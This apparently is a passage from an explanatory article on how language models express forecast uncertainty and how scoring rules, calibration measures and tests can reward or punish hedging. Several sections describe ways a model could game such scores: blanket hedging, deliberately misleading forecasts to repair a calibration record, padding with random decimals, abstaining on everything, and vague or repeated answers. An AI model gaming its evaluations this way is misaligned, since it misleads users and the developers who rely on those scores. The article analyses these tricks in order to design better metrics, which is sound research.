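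People who rate answers for training may also dislike hedges. In 2024, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found a bias against text that expresses uncertainty in human preference data. This counts against the conjecture by Alur and colleagues that human approval taught models to hedge their forecasts. But all of these studies used questions of fact or general text, and readers may tolerate hedging more when they know that nobody can be sure of the answer.

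### Two scales in climate science and intelligence

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts already report how likely something is separately from how good their grounds are. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, set out its current system in a 2010 guidance note, and American intelligence agencies follow a 2015 directive. Both define each probability phrase as a range of probabilities, but the ranges differ.

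| Phrase | IPCC | American intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

Analysts needed such definitions because readers disagree about what the words mean. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

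The second scale, which the IPCC calls "confidence", describes the grounds for a prediction. Its five levels, from very low to very high, reflect how much good evidence there is and how far the evidence and experts agree, and they aren't probabilities. In its 2021 report, the IPCC put the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide at a likely 2.5 to 4°C, with high confidence. It also said it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 if emissions were very high, but gave this low confidence because scientists understand the collapse of ice sheets poorly. The IPCC rates the grounds for these two predictions very differently, although both are physical.

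Intelligence analysts rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, depending mainly on their sources and reasoning. In January 2025 the CIA said with low confidence that the COVID-19 pandemic more likely came from research than from nature. The pandemic has already begun one way or the other, so none of this uncertainty comes from chance. "Low confidence" means that the evidence is thin and that new evidence could reverse the judgement.

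A second scale can also confuse people. If an analyst calls an event 80% likely with moderate confidence, one reader may take the chance to be 80% and another may lower it to 65%. The directive therefore forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 2018 that "confidence" mixes three things: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people could disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. In their experiments, each had a different effect on national security professionals' decisions.

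The decision to raid Osama bin Laden's compound in 2011 shows why the source of uncertainty matters. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) quotes President Obama recalling that whether bin Laden was there was "still a 55/45 situation". He was either in the compound or not, and more surveillance might have settled the question. The raid could also have gone wrong through bad luck, such as a mechanical failure, and more surveillance would not have removed that risk.

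### Three forecasts of 70%

Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to each of three forecasts. The first is that it will rain in London tomorrow. The second is that the Democrats, who won the Senate in November 2026, will win it again in 2028. The third is that the next total solar eclipse visible from Sydney will fall on 22 July 2028, a date the model recalls only vaguely and hasn't looked up. All three are "likely" by both the IPCC's definition and the American one.

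Someone who believes that a calibrated probability is enough would treat physical and social predictions alike. If acting on a 70% forecast costs £400 and brings in £1,000 when the event happens, the expected gain is 0.7 × £1,000 − £400 = £300, whatever the event is. The probability already includes all the model's reasons for doubt, whether they come from chance or from ignorance. Over many such forecasts, a person who acts on them will do equally well with rain, elections and eclipses.

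This is correct for someone who has to decide immediately. But the eclipse date takes a minute to look up. With a probability of 70% the date is right and the person gains £600, and otherwise they keep their £400. The expected gain is now 0.7 × £600 = £420, so looking it up is worth £120. For the Senate, suppose a new poll would move the forecast to either 60% or 80%. Acting pays whenever the probability is above 40%, so the poll wouldn't change the decision and is worth nothing here. The same is true of a slightly better weather forecast. (At a cost of £650, the poll would be worth £25 and the look-up £195.)

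In 1921, the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished a probability from the "weight" of the evidence behind it, which the number leaves out. For example, a coin known to be fair and a coin whose bias could be anything, with every bias equally plausible, each have a 50% chance of landing heads on the first toss. After three heads in a row, the chance of heads on the next toss is still 50% for the fair coin, but it is (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 80% for the other. If readers know which coin a forecast resembles, they can judge how far new evidence should change it.

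The grounds also show how long a forecast will remain useful. A better rain forecast will be available within hours, and by tomorrow night nobody will need either. The Senate forecast will change many times before 2028, so a reader should check its date before using it. The eclipse date won't change, so it only needs to be checked once. Of the three, only the Senate forecast could affect its own outcome, and only if many voters or donors heard it.

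In these comparisons, the rain forecast is more like the Senate forecast than the eclipse forecast, even though rain and eclipses are both physical. The rain and Senate forecasts depend largely on things that haven't happened yet, and a reader can do little about either except wait for better information. The answer to the eclipse question is already in a table. A model that chose its wording by subject would group the eclipse with the rain and hide the one difference that should affect whether the user looks up the answer or waits.

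Someone who favours a single number can reply that a model with a search tool should look the eclipse up, which would bring its probability close to 100%. That is the best solution where it works, but models don't always have such a tool, and some facts, such as the result of a village election, are hard to find. A stronger objection is that readers may count the same doubt twice. If a model says "70%, but I'm not certain", a reader may lower the figure to 60%, although the 70% already allowed for the model's ignorance. The higher threshold that people set for personal statements suggests that this would happen often.

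A model can reduce that risk by describing its grounds plainly instead of adding a second degree of doubt. For the eclipse it could write "70%, from memory; an eclipse table will settle it", and for the Senate "70%, mostly because of events that haven't happened yet; check again after the party conventions". In both cases the reader learns how to get a better estimate if they need one, and is given no reason to change the 70%.

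### Would models just learn the subject?

A model that has to state its grounds may learn the shortcut of writing "there is a chance" about anything political and "I am sure" about anything astronomical, regardless of the question. Ulmer and colleagues found that the use of uncertainty words in ordinary text varies greatly with the subject, so models have plenty of material to learn this habit from. A model with this habit would use the same cautious phrase for whether banks will open on Monday as for the next election, and the same confident phrase for the date of an earthquake as for that of an eclipse.

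A model that already has the probability doesn't have to change its likelihood phrases with the setting. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues presented the same risk estimates as predictions about floods, cancer, drug reactions, gambling, restaurants and sightings of the northern lights, and GPT-5.4's phrases hardly changed. However, the other models' phrases did change, and in ordinary use a model must estimate the probability before it can describe it.

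Researchers can also check whether a model's stated grounds are true. Suppose a model gives a probability of 70% and attributes its uncertainty to events that haven't happened yet. Researchers can then show it the official result or an eclipse table. If its probability jumps to 99%, it was uncertain because it lacked information, and its stated grounds were wrong. The same check works for the half-remembered eclipse and for last June's election, so a model that had learned to choose its grounds only by subject would fail on one of them.

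The software around a model can record some grounds for a prediction without relying on the model to judge itself, such as whether the model searched, how old its newest source is and whether the event's date has already passed. Because models are poor at describing how firm their estimates are, developers could start by showing users these facts.

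## How to score hedging without rewarding vagueness

Developers train models to improve their scores, so the choice of score affects how a model hedges. Suppose a test has 100 questions like the date of an eclipse, where the favoured answer is always right, and 100 questions like the winner of a close election, where the favoured answer is right 70% of the time. Ana assigns the favoured answer a probability of 85% on every question. Ben assigns it 99% on the eclipse questions and 70% on the election questions. Ben's forecasts are far more useful, but expected calibration error, one of the most common scores, ranks Ana first because her 85% confidence exactly matches her accuracy across the whole test, while Ben's 99% is slightly too low for the eclipses.

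### Why calibration alone rewards blanket hedging

Ana's favoured answers are right 170 times out of 200, which matches the 85% confidence she gives each one, so her expected calibration error is 0. Ben's election forecasts also match the results, but his eclipse forecasts are one percentage point too low, so his error is 0.005. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks Ben ahead. Ana scores 0.0225 on the eclipses and 0.2325 on the elections, an average of 0.1275. Ben scores 0.0001 and 0.21, an average of 0.105.

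Ana's perfect calibration depends on the mix of questions. If someone asks her only about elections, she says she is 85% confident but is right 70% of the time.

Luck in real results gives vague forecasters a further advantage. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that replacing all of a forecaster's probabilities with their average never raises the expected calibration error, whatever the outcomes. Ben's average across all his forecasts is 84.5%. If bad luck made the favoured answer right in only 65 of the 100 elections, his error would be 0.03, but saying 84.5% every time would have reduced it to 0.02. Grouping forecasts into bins, the usual remedy, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an honest forecaster whose forecasts fill ten bins has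 roughly three times as much error from luck as someone who always gives the same number. In the paper's tests on image classifiers, changing the number of bins from 5 to 2,000 reversed the relationship between calibration error and the quality of the predictions.

A forecaster can also improve a bad calibration record on purpose. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) cites earlier findings that people can lower their calibration error by choosing new forecasts based on past results. If only 65 of Ben's 100 forecasts of 70% came true, he could say 70% for each of the next 17 eclipses. All 17 would happen, bringing his record at 70% to 82 out of 117, which is almost exactly right. His calibration would improve because he gave 17 people bad information. Under the Brier score, each of those forecasts would receive a penalty of 0.09, while a forecast near 100% would receive almost none.

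Hartline and colleagues propose a calibration measure that removes the reward for dishonesty. It splits the forecasts at a cut-off, adds up the gaps between forecast and outcome on each side, squares the two totals and averages the result over all possible cut-offs. Stating the true probabilities gives the best possible expected score. But Ana's errors on the two kinds of question cancel out, so her expected score is just as good as that of someone who says 100% and 70%, and slightly better than Ben's. If the mix of questions varied at random, honest forecasts would score slightly better than hers. So even a repaired calibration measure hardly penalises blanket hedging, and researchers need a score that also rewards telling the questions apart.

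### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score already contains such a reward, and the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate it out. Take all the forecasts with the same stated probability p_k. Let w_k be their share of all forecasts and f_k the fraction of those events that happened. The average squared gap within this group is

(p_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k)

by the same algebra that shows the Brier score to be proper. Averaging over all the groups gives

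Brier score = Σ w_k(p_k − f_k)² + Σ w_k f_k(1 − f_k)

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) credits this first step to Sanders. The second step uses a general rule about variance: the variance of all the outcomes equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance between them. With r for the base rate,

r(1 − r) = Σ w_k f_k(1 − f_k) + Σ w_k(f_k − r)²

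Substituting this into the previous line gives Murphy's split:

Brier score = Σ w_k(p_k − f_k)² − Σ w_k(f_k − r)² + r(1 − r)

*Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) calls the three terms miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. Discrimination has a minus sign because it improves the score, and lower scores are better. Ana's 200 forecasts form one group, whose frequency equals the base rate of 85%. Ben's forecasts form two groups, with frequencies of 100% and 70%, each 15 points from the base rate.

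| | Ana (always 85%) | Ben (99% and 70%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.00005 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1275 | 0.1275 |
| Brier score | 0.1275 | 0.10505 |

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that the uncertainty term is the score of someone who always states the base rate. A forecast therefore beats that baseline only if its discrimination exceeds its miscalibration. The skill score is discrimination minus miscalibration, divided by uncertainty. Ana's skill score is 0 and Ben's is 0.18.

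The split depends on which of the two confidence formats researchers use. The table treats each number as confidence in the favoured answer. If the forecasters instead give the probability of "yes", and "no" is the favoured answer to half of each kind of question, Ana says 85% or 15%. Her discrimination rises from 0 to 0.1225, because she gets credit for knowing which answer to favour. Ben's rises to 0.145. Their Brier scores don't change, and neither does the gap of 0.0225 between them. Researchers who want to test whether a model's confidence separates its safe answers from its doubtful ones should therefore use confidence in the favoured answer.

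Discrimination reported alone is easy to fake. If Ana adds random decimals, saying 85.01% on one question and 84.97% on another, every forecast becomes a group of one and every group's frequency is 0 or 1. Her discrimination rises to the maximum of 0.1275, her miscalibration rises by almost the same amount, and her Brier score hardly changes. Discrimination also ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that a forecaster who gives 0% to everything that happens and 100% to everything that doesn't has perfect discrimination and the worst possible miscalibration. Researchers can prevent both tricks by fixing a few wide bins in advance and reporting all three terms with the total.

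### Calibration within groups

A simpler way to reveal Ana's miscalibration is to check each kind of question separately. She is 15 points too low on eclipses and 15 points too high on elections, so her average error within groups is 0.15, while Ben's is still 0.005.

Multicalibration requires a forecaster to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. In every group, and at every stated probability, events must happen as often as the forecaster says. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea to protect groups of people from discrimination in predictions such as who will repay a loan. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues applied it to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024). Their example is a model whose confidence is right on average but too high for citations for mathematical theorems and too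 low for the capitals of American states.

Detommaso and colleagues also use multicalibration to correct a model. Their program finds the combination of group and stated probability with the largest error, weighted by how common that combination is, and changes those forecasts to the observed frequency. It repeats this until no large error remains. It would change Ana's eclipse forecasts to 100% and her election forecasts to 70%, lowering her Brier score to 0.105. They formed the groups by clustering similar questions or by asking the model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. For forecasts, those questions could include "Does a law fix the date?" and "Could anyone change the outcome before then?"

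The procedure needs a lot of data because two subjects, four kinds of regularity, three time ranges and ten levels of probability make 240 combinations. With only a few hundred past forecasts, the program would mostly fit random noise.

A forecaster can pass a test of calibration within groups by stating each group's base rate. Suppose half of the elections are safe, with the favourite winning 90% of them, and the other half are even. Ben's 70% is still perfectly calibrated for elections as a group, but he is hedging indiscriminately, because he gives safe and even elections the same probability. He scores 0.21, and someone who said 90% for the safe elections and 50% for the even ones would score 0.17.

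Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a real case of this. They took a program that estimates the chance that a model's answer is correct and calibrated it by topic. For computer-security answers rated between 70% and 80%, the average rating was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were right. But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the others, even though the ratings for the two groups were almost the same.

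Fedorova and colleagues then added groups based on the reasoning, such as whether the model had expressed doubt or checked a step. This lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of factual questions. Using the reasoning groups alone, without topics, also improved calibration across topics. They tested one small model on facts rather than forecasts, but the result is a reason not to rely on subject labels, since the average for a group such as "politics" can hide as much miscalibration as the overall average.

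### Near-certainties and the logarithmic score

The Brier score gives a model very little reason to report more than 95% confidence in anything. If an event is certain, saying 95% instead of 99.9% adds a penalty of only about 0.0025. The expected extra penalty for a wrong probability is the square of its distance from the true one, so saying 95% about a certainty adds no more than saying 45% about an even chance.

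Confusing a 5% chance with a 0.1% chance usually matters much more to a user than confusing 50% with 45%. For example, someone might be able to pay £100 to avoid a possible loss of £10,000. If the chance of the loss is 5%, the expected loss is £500, so they should pay. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is £10, so paying is a waste.

The logarithmic score, which developers also use as a training reward, punishes hedging on certainties more. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, it is

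Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

It is also a proper scoring rule. The table compares the two.

| Stated probability | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 85% | 0.0225 | 0.7225 | 0.16 | 1.90 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.051 | 3.00 |
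| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.9980 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

On the logarithmic score, saying 95% instead of 99.9% about a certainty worsens the score by 0.05, about ten times as much as saying 45% about an even chance. Murphy's split works here too, since *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every proper score divides into the same three terms. Ana scores 0.423 and Ben scores 0.310. Ben's miscalibration comes entirely from saying 99% about certainties. It is about 4% as large as his discrimination on this score, compared with 0.2% on the Brier score.

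The drawback is that a few confident mistakes can outweigh everything else. Someone who says 100% and is wrong gets an infinitely bad score. Someone who says 99.9% instead of 95% needs about 78 correct forecasts to make up for one wrong one. That penalty is fair when the forecaster is wrong, but sometimes the error is in the answer key. If 100 events were certain to happen and the answer key records two incorrectly, a forecaster who said 95% every time scores better than one who said 99.9%.

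Test-makers and developers often limit how extreme a forecast can be to avoid infinite penalties. But a ceiling like the 95% in Kevin Murphy's instructions hides the difference between safe predictions and certain ones. A limit of 99.99% would still keep penalties finite (9.2 at worst), and test-makers could check the outcomes of all confident misses by hand.

Neither score stops a forecaster from gambling when only first place counts. In a contest with many similar entrants, someone who pushes every forecast towards 0% or 100% will usually do worse but has a better chance of coming first by luck. Developers who keep only the best of hundreds of runs would be selecting for this kind of luck, so they should retest that run on new questions.

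### A test that separates subject from regularity

Ben's forecasts don't show whether he understands regularities, because all the physical outcomes in this test are certain and all the social ones are uncertain. He could earn his score by hedging on every social question. A useful test must therefore include predictable social events and unpredictable physical ones.

For many subjects, researchers can set a question's difficulty by choosing a threshold from past records. If a river's flow in mid-March has exceeded some level in 70% of past years, they can ask whether it will do so next year. They can do the same with the number of patients who arrive at a hospital on a Monday. The table gives examples at three levels of difficulty.

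| Past frequency | Physical question | Social question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% or more | Will the temperature in Singapore reach 25°C tomorrow? | Will the London Stock Exchange open on its next scheduled trading day? |
| About 70% | Will the river's flow exceed its chosen level? | Will the hospital's arrivals exceed their chosen level? |
| About 50% | Will an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more strike anywhere in the next 17 days? | Will a given share index close higher tomorrow than today? |

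Equal past frequencies don't guarantee equal difficulty. Today's river level is a good guide to tomorrow's, while today's share prices are almost no guide to whether tomorrow's will be higher. Researchers could ask about dates far enough ahead that current conditions don't help, or give the model only the past frequency. They could then compare its stated confidence with that frequency:

log-odds of stated confidence = a + b × log-odds of past frequency + c × (1 if social, 0 if physical)

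If b is close to 1, the model's confidence follows the regularity, and if it is close to 0, the model hedges to the same degree on everything. The number c measures how much the model lowers its confidence in a prediction merely because it is social. If c is −0.5, a model that gives a physical event 90% would give an equally frequent social event about 85%. The social series need checking for trends, since last decade's hospital arrivals may be a poor guide to this year's.

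A model could pass this part of the test by repeating the frequencies, which is what it should do if it has no other information. A second part therefore has to include current information and measure how well the model separates events that happen from those that don't within each group. Accuracy can't replace this measure because it ignores how confident a forecast is. Yang and colleagues point out that if an event has a 60% chance, a forecaster who says 60% and one who says 100% are right equally often, but their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40 (lower is better).

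The labels should include the time until the event as well as its subject. In Le's market data, weather prices were too extreme within two days of the outcome and too cautious before that, so a test that combined the two periods could miss both errors. Researchers should also set the labels before anyone knows the outcomes, because a person who sorts the questions afterwards can make almost any pattern appear.

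Each group also needs its own baseline, because base rates differ between subjects. For near-certain questions, researchers should subtract the baseline's score instead of dividing by it. The baseline scores 0 on Ana and Ben's eclipses, so the skill score can't be computed, but the differences of 0.0225 and 0.0001 are still easy to read.

Two models should be compared on the same questions. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy's system had a Brier Index of 83.8 on market questions and Foresight-32B had 81.0, an apparent gap of 2.8 points. But Foresight entered only the second of two rounds, on which Murphy's system scored 86.7, so the gap on the questions both answered was 5.7 points.

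### How many questions a test needs

Detecting Ana's hedging on certainties takes very few questions. If her 85% were right, 19 correct answers in a row would have less than a 5% chance. Detecting finer differences takes far more questions. Suppose a model says 95% about 120 independent events, and at most two of them fail to happen. That would occur only about 6% of the time if the true rate were 95%, but about 88% of the time if it were 99%. So about 120 questions are enough to show that a model which says 95% should have said 99%.

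The table shows roughly how many independent questions are needed for at least about an 80% chance of detecting the error, with about a 5% risk of detecting one that isn't there.

| The model says | True frequency | Questions needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 100% | 19 |
| 85% | 70% | 45 |
| 95% | 99% | 120 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 470 |

A design with two subjects, three levels of difficulty and two time ranges has 12 groups. With 120 questions per group, it needs 1,440 questions, far more than the nine weather questions in Nel's study. Neighbouring rivers flood together, so researchers would also have to spread the questions over many places and dates. They could save effort by using the largest samples only for the near-certain groups, where small differences in probability matter most.

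### Specific answers and hedging words

A model can avoid being wrong by being vague. "The government will face difficulties next year" is true in almost any year, and a grader who checks only accuracy will reward it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite problem in exams, where a bluffing student writes "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn". A good score should give credit for the exact date only if the student has reason to believe it.

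One way is to compare the probability that an answer gives to the truth with the probability that an uninformed person would give it:

Information score = log₂(probability given to the truth ÷ baseline probability)

For a birthday, the baseline is 1/365 for each day. The answer "autumn, 90% sure" spreads 90% over 91 days and 10% over the rest of the year. It gains 1.9 points if the birthday is in autumn and loses 2.9 if it isn't. The answer "30 September, 90% sure" gains 8.4 points if it is right and loses 3.3 if it is wrong. If that date has only a 2% chance of being right, the overconfident answer loses about 3 points on average, while a calibrated "autumn, 90% sure" gains about 1.4. The empty forecast about the government gains nothing, because its baseline probability was already 100%.

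Forecasts of quantities can use the interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972. For a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, it is

Interval score = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the true value falls outside it

A forecast range's score is its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If tomorrow's high is 18°C, a forecast of 15–20°C scores 5 and a forecast of 0–35°C scores 35. If the high is 21°C, the narrow range gets a 20-point penalty and scores 25, which is still better than the wide range's 35. To combine temperature scores with scores for, say, unemployment figures, a grader has to divide each score by the typical spread of that quantity.

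A model could raise its information score by repeating itself. "The Democrats will win the presidency" and "the Republican candidate will lose it" mean nearly the same thing, but a grader who scores every sentence would count both. The grader can avoid this by writing a fixed list of questions before seeing the answer, working out what probability the answer implies for each, and using the baseline wherever it implies none.

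To score an answer like "a Labour win is likely", a grader also has to turn the hedge into a number. Of the three methods that Wang and Zhang describe, a fixed table is the most transparent, but the result can depend on which table the grader chooses. The middle of the IPCC's range for "likely" is 83%, while the middle of the American intelligence range is about 68%. If the events a model calls "likely" happen 70% of the time, the model looks badly overconfident under the IPCC table and almost perfectly calibrated under the American one.

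The second method, which derives the number from how often the model has been right when using a phrase, rewards blanket hedging again. If Ana called every answer "likely" and 85% of them were right, the grader would take her "likely" to mean 85%, and she would appear perfectly calibrated. The number should instead come from what readers understand by the word.

When a second model interprets the hedge in context, its own assumptions about the event can influence the probability it assigns. Because models interpret hedges differently depending on whether the statement is true, as noted earlier, the grader must not have access to the outcome. Even then, it may assign "likely" a higher probability for an eclipse than for an election. Thomas Wallsten and colleagues found in 1986 that people likewise gave such words higher probabilities for events they considered common than for those they considered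 rare. If the grader does this, a test of whether models hedge differently by subject could measure the grader's assumptions instead. To check, researchers can replace the event with a neutral phrase such as "event X" and see whether the grader's number changes.

Some phrases don't correspond to a number. "A Labour win can't be ruled out" is compatible with 2% and with 60%. A grader can score such a phrase as if the model had given the baseline probability, so that the model gains nothing by using it, or can ask the model for a number. Numbers are easier to score, but Kalai and colleagues note that they can sound unnatural, as when a model says it is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday.

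### Scoring "I don't know"

Most tests for language models give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Since a guess might earn a point and "I don't know" never does, a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 four-choice questions correctly but can do no better than chance on the other 40. One answers "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets about 10 more right and scores about 70. A developer who selects by score will therefore keep the model that presents guesses as answers.

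Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has probability c of being right can expect

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when c is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but that penalty would make it worth answering from 67% upwards.) At a threshold of 75%, the honest model in the example still scores 60, while the guesser scores 70 − 3 × 30 = −20.

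This changes the incentive to guess but doesn't improve a model's ability to tell which of its answers are correct. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that wrong answers aren't always random guesses, because models also repeat common human misconceptions. A model with high confidence in a misconception will answer at any threshold. However, there is evidence that models can make some use of their own confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o abstained more often on multiple-choice questions when its confidence was low, even without being given a threshold. Confidence predicted its abstentions far better than question difficulty did.

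For forecasts, a single threshold discards too much information. At 75%, Ben should decline all the elections, although his 70% would be useful to anyone who has to act. His 99% on the eclipses would earn no more than a bare 76%. Using several thresholds recovers the difference. If a model answers at 50% and declines at 75%, its confidence lies somewhere between the two. With every threshold from 0% to 100%, and with the stakes rescaled to a gain of 1 − t for a right answer and a loss of t for a wrong one, a model with confidence p averages

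p − p²/2 if it is right, and −p²/2 if it is wrong

which is the Brier score in another form, reversed and halved, with a constant added for right answers. So asking a model for a probability does the same job as asking it when it would rather stay silent, and takes only one question.

A model can still exploit the threshold rule in two ways. It can decline every question, which guarantees a score of 0 and beats any model whose answers are right less often than the threshold requires. Test-makers should therefore publish the share of questions answered. On forecasts, they can also score a refusal as if the model had given the baseline probability, so declining a safe prediction scores worse than making it. A model can also replace "I don't know" with an answer too vague to be wrong. A grader who accepts any true statement would give "sometime in autumn" a full point, so the rule works only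 if the question specifies how exact the answer has to be.
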